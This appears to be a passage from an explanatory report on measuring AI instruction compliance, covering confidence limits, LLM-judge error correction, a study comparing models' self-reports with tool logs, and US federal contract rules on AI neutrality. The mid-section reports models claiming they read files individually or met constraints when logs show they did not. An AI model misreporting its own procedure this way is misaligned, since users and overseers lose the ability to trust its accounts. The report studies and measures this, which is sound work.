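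The worst-wording figures can be low by chance. If all five wordings had a true compliance rate of 90%, the lowest of the five measured rates would still average about 88% with 240 independent answers per wording. The 87% for neutrality is therefore weak evidence that any wording is worse than the others. The word limit's fall from 94% to 86% is too large to explain this way. A tester can settle whether the worst wording is really worse by running it again on new requests.

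### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the word counter finds no failures in 300 outputs. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing 300 successes in a row. The highest failure rate p that n successes leave open, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a system complies in all 300 trials of a setting, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit. After 20 perfect summaries, which many people would find convincing, the limit is still 14%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

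This calculation requires independent trials. If the 300 outputs came from 30 requests sent ten times each, and all ten answers to a request always passed or failed together, the tester would have only 30 independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. Failures cluster by request, though less completely than this, so the tester usually learns more from new requests than from further repeats. The tester can avoid overstating the certainty of an average by computing one score per request and calculating the margin of error from those scores.

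Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. The 4-point effect of the neutrality instruction might mean that 7% of answers became neutral and 3% stopped being neutral. In that case, even if all 240 answers in each version were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, so the instruction might have had no effect. With 1,000 separate requests, the margin would be about 2 points. These margins come from comparing the two answers to each request, and they would be larger if the two runs were treated as unrelated samples.

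### Correcting for the judge's errors

A word counter's score needs no correction, but an LLM judge's usually does. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the outputs that comply and rejects 80% of those that don't. If p is the true compliance rate, the judge will report

q = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p).

Solving this for p gives p = (q − 0.20) / 0.75, so the 90% in the table implies a true rate of about 93%. In 1,000 outputs, about 933 would comply, and the judge would accept 887 of those plus 13 of the 67 that don't comply, for a total of 900. Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests that sometimes miss a disease or find one that isn't there.

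Despite its poor record on bad outputs, the judge understates compliance because good outputs are so much more common that it wrongly rejects more of them than it wrongly accepts bad ones. With this judge, reported rates above 80% are too low and those below 80% are too high. For example, a reported 57.5% means that only half the outputs comply. A reported 96% would imply a true rate above 100%, suggesting that the error rates don't fit this set of outputs or that chance has distorted one of the figures.

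The judge's error rates have to come from human labels. Two people grade a random sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then resolve their disagreements. The tester calculates the share of outputs labelled compliant that the judge accepted, and the share of those labelled non-compliant that it rejected. Non-compliant outputs are scarce when compliance is high, so the estimated rejection rate is often very uncertain. If the sample contains 15 non-compliant outputs and the judge rejected 12 of them, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 96%. This uncertainty alone would put the true compliance rate anywhere from 89% to 94%.

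A more efficient method is to have people grade 100 outputs that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected. If 98 of the accepted outputs and 47 of the rejected ones comply, and the judge accepted 90% of all outputs, the true compliance rate is about 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.47, or 93%. Calculating the judge's error rates directly from these 200 labels would be misleading, because rejected outputs make up half of this sample but only a tenth of the full set. The judge would appear to accept just 68% of compliant outputs.

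The judge's error rates can also differ between the versions being compared. A neutrality instruction may lead the model to write "both sides" and "complex" more often, and those words could sway the judge. Suppose 80% of outputs comply with or without the instruction, but the judge wrongly accepts 40% of the bad ones with the instruction and 20% without it. The instruction would then seem to raise compliance by 4 points when it had no effect. Human reviewers should therefore label outputs from both versions.

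None of this corrects for bias in the human graders. If they all sympathise with tenants, the corrected score will measure neutrality as tenants see it. For a political setting, the tester should recruit graders from both sides and report how often they agreed. The tester should also report which judge produced the scores, since changing the judge in COMPLEXIF moved a model's score by about 7 points on average.

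### Constraints that leave no trace in the text

As with "read every file first", users can tell only from a log whether a system read twelve reports individually, since a single batch operation could produce an equally good summary. Sometimes the procedure itself matters. For example, an instruction to mask people's names before analysing a file protects them only if the system masks the names first, but the final text may look the same either way.

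The tester needs the log that the software records as it runs the model's tools, rather than the model's description of its work. If only eleven of the twelve reads are separate, the system fails the test, though the tester may also want to record the share that were separate.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their procedure with logs of what they did. In the main experiment, six models, all now out of date, checked 50 files, which they could open one at a time or hand to a batch tool. Shin ran each model ten times under each of four prompts, for 240 sessions. The table shows the percentage of files each model read individually.

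| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | User is "a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

The *compliance gap* is the share of sessions in which the model claims to follow the procedure, minus the share in which the log shows that it did. With the plainest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 claimed compliance in all ten sessions but complied in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. Across the six models, at least 90% of the 60 sessions with this prompt contained such a claim, and the model complied in none of them.

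The 0% result is hard to interpret because Shin describes the plainest prompt only as "check these files", which doesn't ask for individual reading. If that was the whole instruction, a batch operation was a sensible way to do the job, and 0% is the baseline without the constraint. The models' claims suggest that the procedure did appear somewhere in the prompt, in which case stating it more emphatically made a great difference. Either way, an explicit ban on batch reading raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for four of the six models. Claude's statements were false whatever the prompt asked for.

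With only ten sessions per model and prompt, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. Some of the differences are also hard to explain, such as why GPT-4o ignored the explicit ban completely but read 62% of the files individually for a senior auditor.

In another experiment, Shin removed the batch tool, and three models then read an average of 75% of the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini read all of them this way, and Llama read 24%. A single correction during the session also fixed the problem in all 30 sessions that had used the plain prompt. An operator who needs files read individually would therefore do well to remove the batch tool and have a program check the log and send a correction when necessary.

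Models sometimes failed to comply even without a batch tool to use as a shortcut. When they had to find and mask personal information before analysing it, average compliance was only 4%, compared with 97% when they had to record a reason for each decision. Shin's explanation is that training rewards good text but not unseen steps. The results fit this explanation, since recorded reasons are text and masking is an extra step, but the tasks differed in other ways and Shin didn't vary the reward to test it.

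### A model's word as evidence

Shin also tested whether people could detect non-compliance from the text alone. Nine non-experts read the text from 29 pairs of sessions and judged whether the model had complied, partly complied or only claimed to. Their agreement was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13), and their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Majority verdicts picked at random from the three labels would all be wrong about 0.2% of the time, so the raters probably shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like.

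Six language models that read the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing. A program that read the logs was right at least 95% of the time on the simpler question of whether the model had complied.

The paper's claim that no reader, human or machine, could detect the gap from text goes too far. The proof concerns only the part of a model's behaviour that its text doesn't predict, and it assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text, so it follows easily that the text can't reveal it. The size of that part has to be measured, and the language models' results suggest that the text does contain some information about the gap.

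A model's claim that it complied is weak evidence. Its value depends on how often the model makes the same claim after failing to comply. If a model complies in half of all sessions, and claims compliance in all of those and in 90% of the others, the claim should raise a user's confidence from 50% to only 53%. Kruthof found a similar problem with constraints on the text itself, where models' closing checklists marked nearly every constraint they had stretched or broken as met. An admission of failure is probably much better evidence, because a model that followed the instruction would seldom report that it hadn't.

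Users who can't see a log can ask for details that only the files contain. Shin planted errors in files to check whether models had examined them, and a user could similarly ask for a specific figure from each of the twelve reports. Correct answers would show that the system had accessed all twelve, but a system that processed them in a batch would also pass.

### Neutrality as a term of federal contracts

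Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the large language models that the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' outputs.

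The second principle has an exception for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A system can therefore give a one-sided answer to a federal employee who asks for the best case for rent control without breaching the principle. The meaning of "readily accessible" is less clear. It might allow a slant that the operator discloses, for example in a published system prompt, but prohibit the same slant in a hidden one.

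The word "intentionally" also makes a breach hard to prove by testing. Matched prompts can show that a model favours tenants, but not whether its developer intended it to. An accidental slant from the training data would violate the neutrality requirement, but perhaps not the ban on intentionally encoding judgments.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as memo M-26-04, tells federal agencies how to apply the order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued it in December 2025. The memo covers any language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. Agencies don't have to apply it to free open-source models either, but they should check those models before using them.

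Every vendor must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, including system prompts, content filters, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the methods and results of bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test. A reseller may have to disclose any filters or further training it has added. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

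The memo also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if an agency finds non-compliance and the vendor refuses to correct it. New solicitations had to include such terms immediately, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report violations. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

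The memo mainly requires documents. Agencies must get enough information to decide whether a model complies, but the memo sets no minimum score, number of test prompts or acceptable failure rate, and even the bias tests are optional. A vendor could supply all four required items and still leave the agency with little idea of how often the model gives slanted answers.

In an interview with Federal News Network, Jose Arrieta, a former federal acquisition official, welcomed the memo as a workable basis for buying AI but asked how agencies could audit a model without an explicit audit policy, and what would trigger a termination for cause. Flexibility has some advantages, though. Vought notes that truth-seeking probably matters more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, so a single neutrality score for every purchase would make little sense.

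### What agencies have put in their contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the memo into a contract clause. The clause applies where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. For now, it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

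Part of the clause is easier to test than the executive order because it concerns what the model produces, so a tester doesn't have to prove intent. The system's default responses must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must run documented bias tests, with prompt pairs and ambiguous questions "where feasible", and re-verify compliance every year unless the government specifies another schedule. It must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality and provide features that let the government log and audit how people use the system.

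If the contractor materially fails to comply, the government can issue a notice and set a deadline for correcting the problem. After that, it can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or pursue termination. The Department of Energy also tells its officers to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in solicitations, but it gives no figures and doesn't specify a threshold for neutrality. Its contractors can therefore lose money for failing a test with no defined passing score, unless the individual contract sets one.

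The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, took longer and ended up with less demanding wording. It published a draft clause in March and a revised one on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies still objected to parts of the revised clause, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

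The final version largely drops that term and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. This keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but requires only reasonable efforts to meet it, so a biased answer wouldn't by itself put the contractor in breach.

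The remaining neutrality provisions mainly let the government test the model. It may run automated assessments for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved the problem. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases biased output or weakens safeguards. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

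The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and that GSA planned to add it to its main multi-vendor contracts on 6 November. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't use its standard licence to rule out the government's tests. Formal rulemaking will follow, and the wording may change again.

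An agency that set a pass mark would also need to choose a sample size. Suppose a contract required even-handed answers to at least 95% of prompt pairs, and a model passed 95 of 100. The true rate could be from about 89% to 98%, so neither side could tell whether the model met the requirement. The agency could demand 59 passes in a row, which would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 95%. But a model with a true rate of 98% would pass that test only about 30% of the time.

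With 300 pairs and up to eight failures allowed, the same model would pass about 85% of the time, while one at exactly 95% would pass less than 5% of the time. These figures assume independent pairs and an error-free grader, so an agency using an LLM judge would also have to measure the judge's errors before withholding payment.
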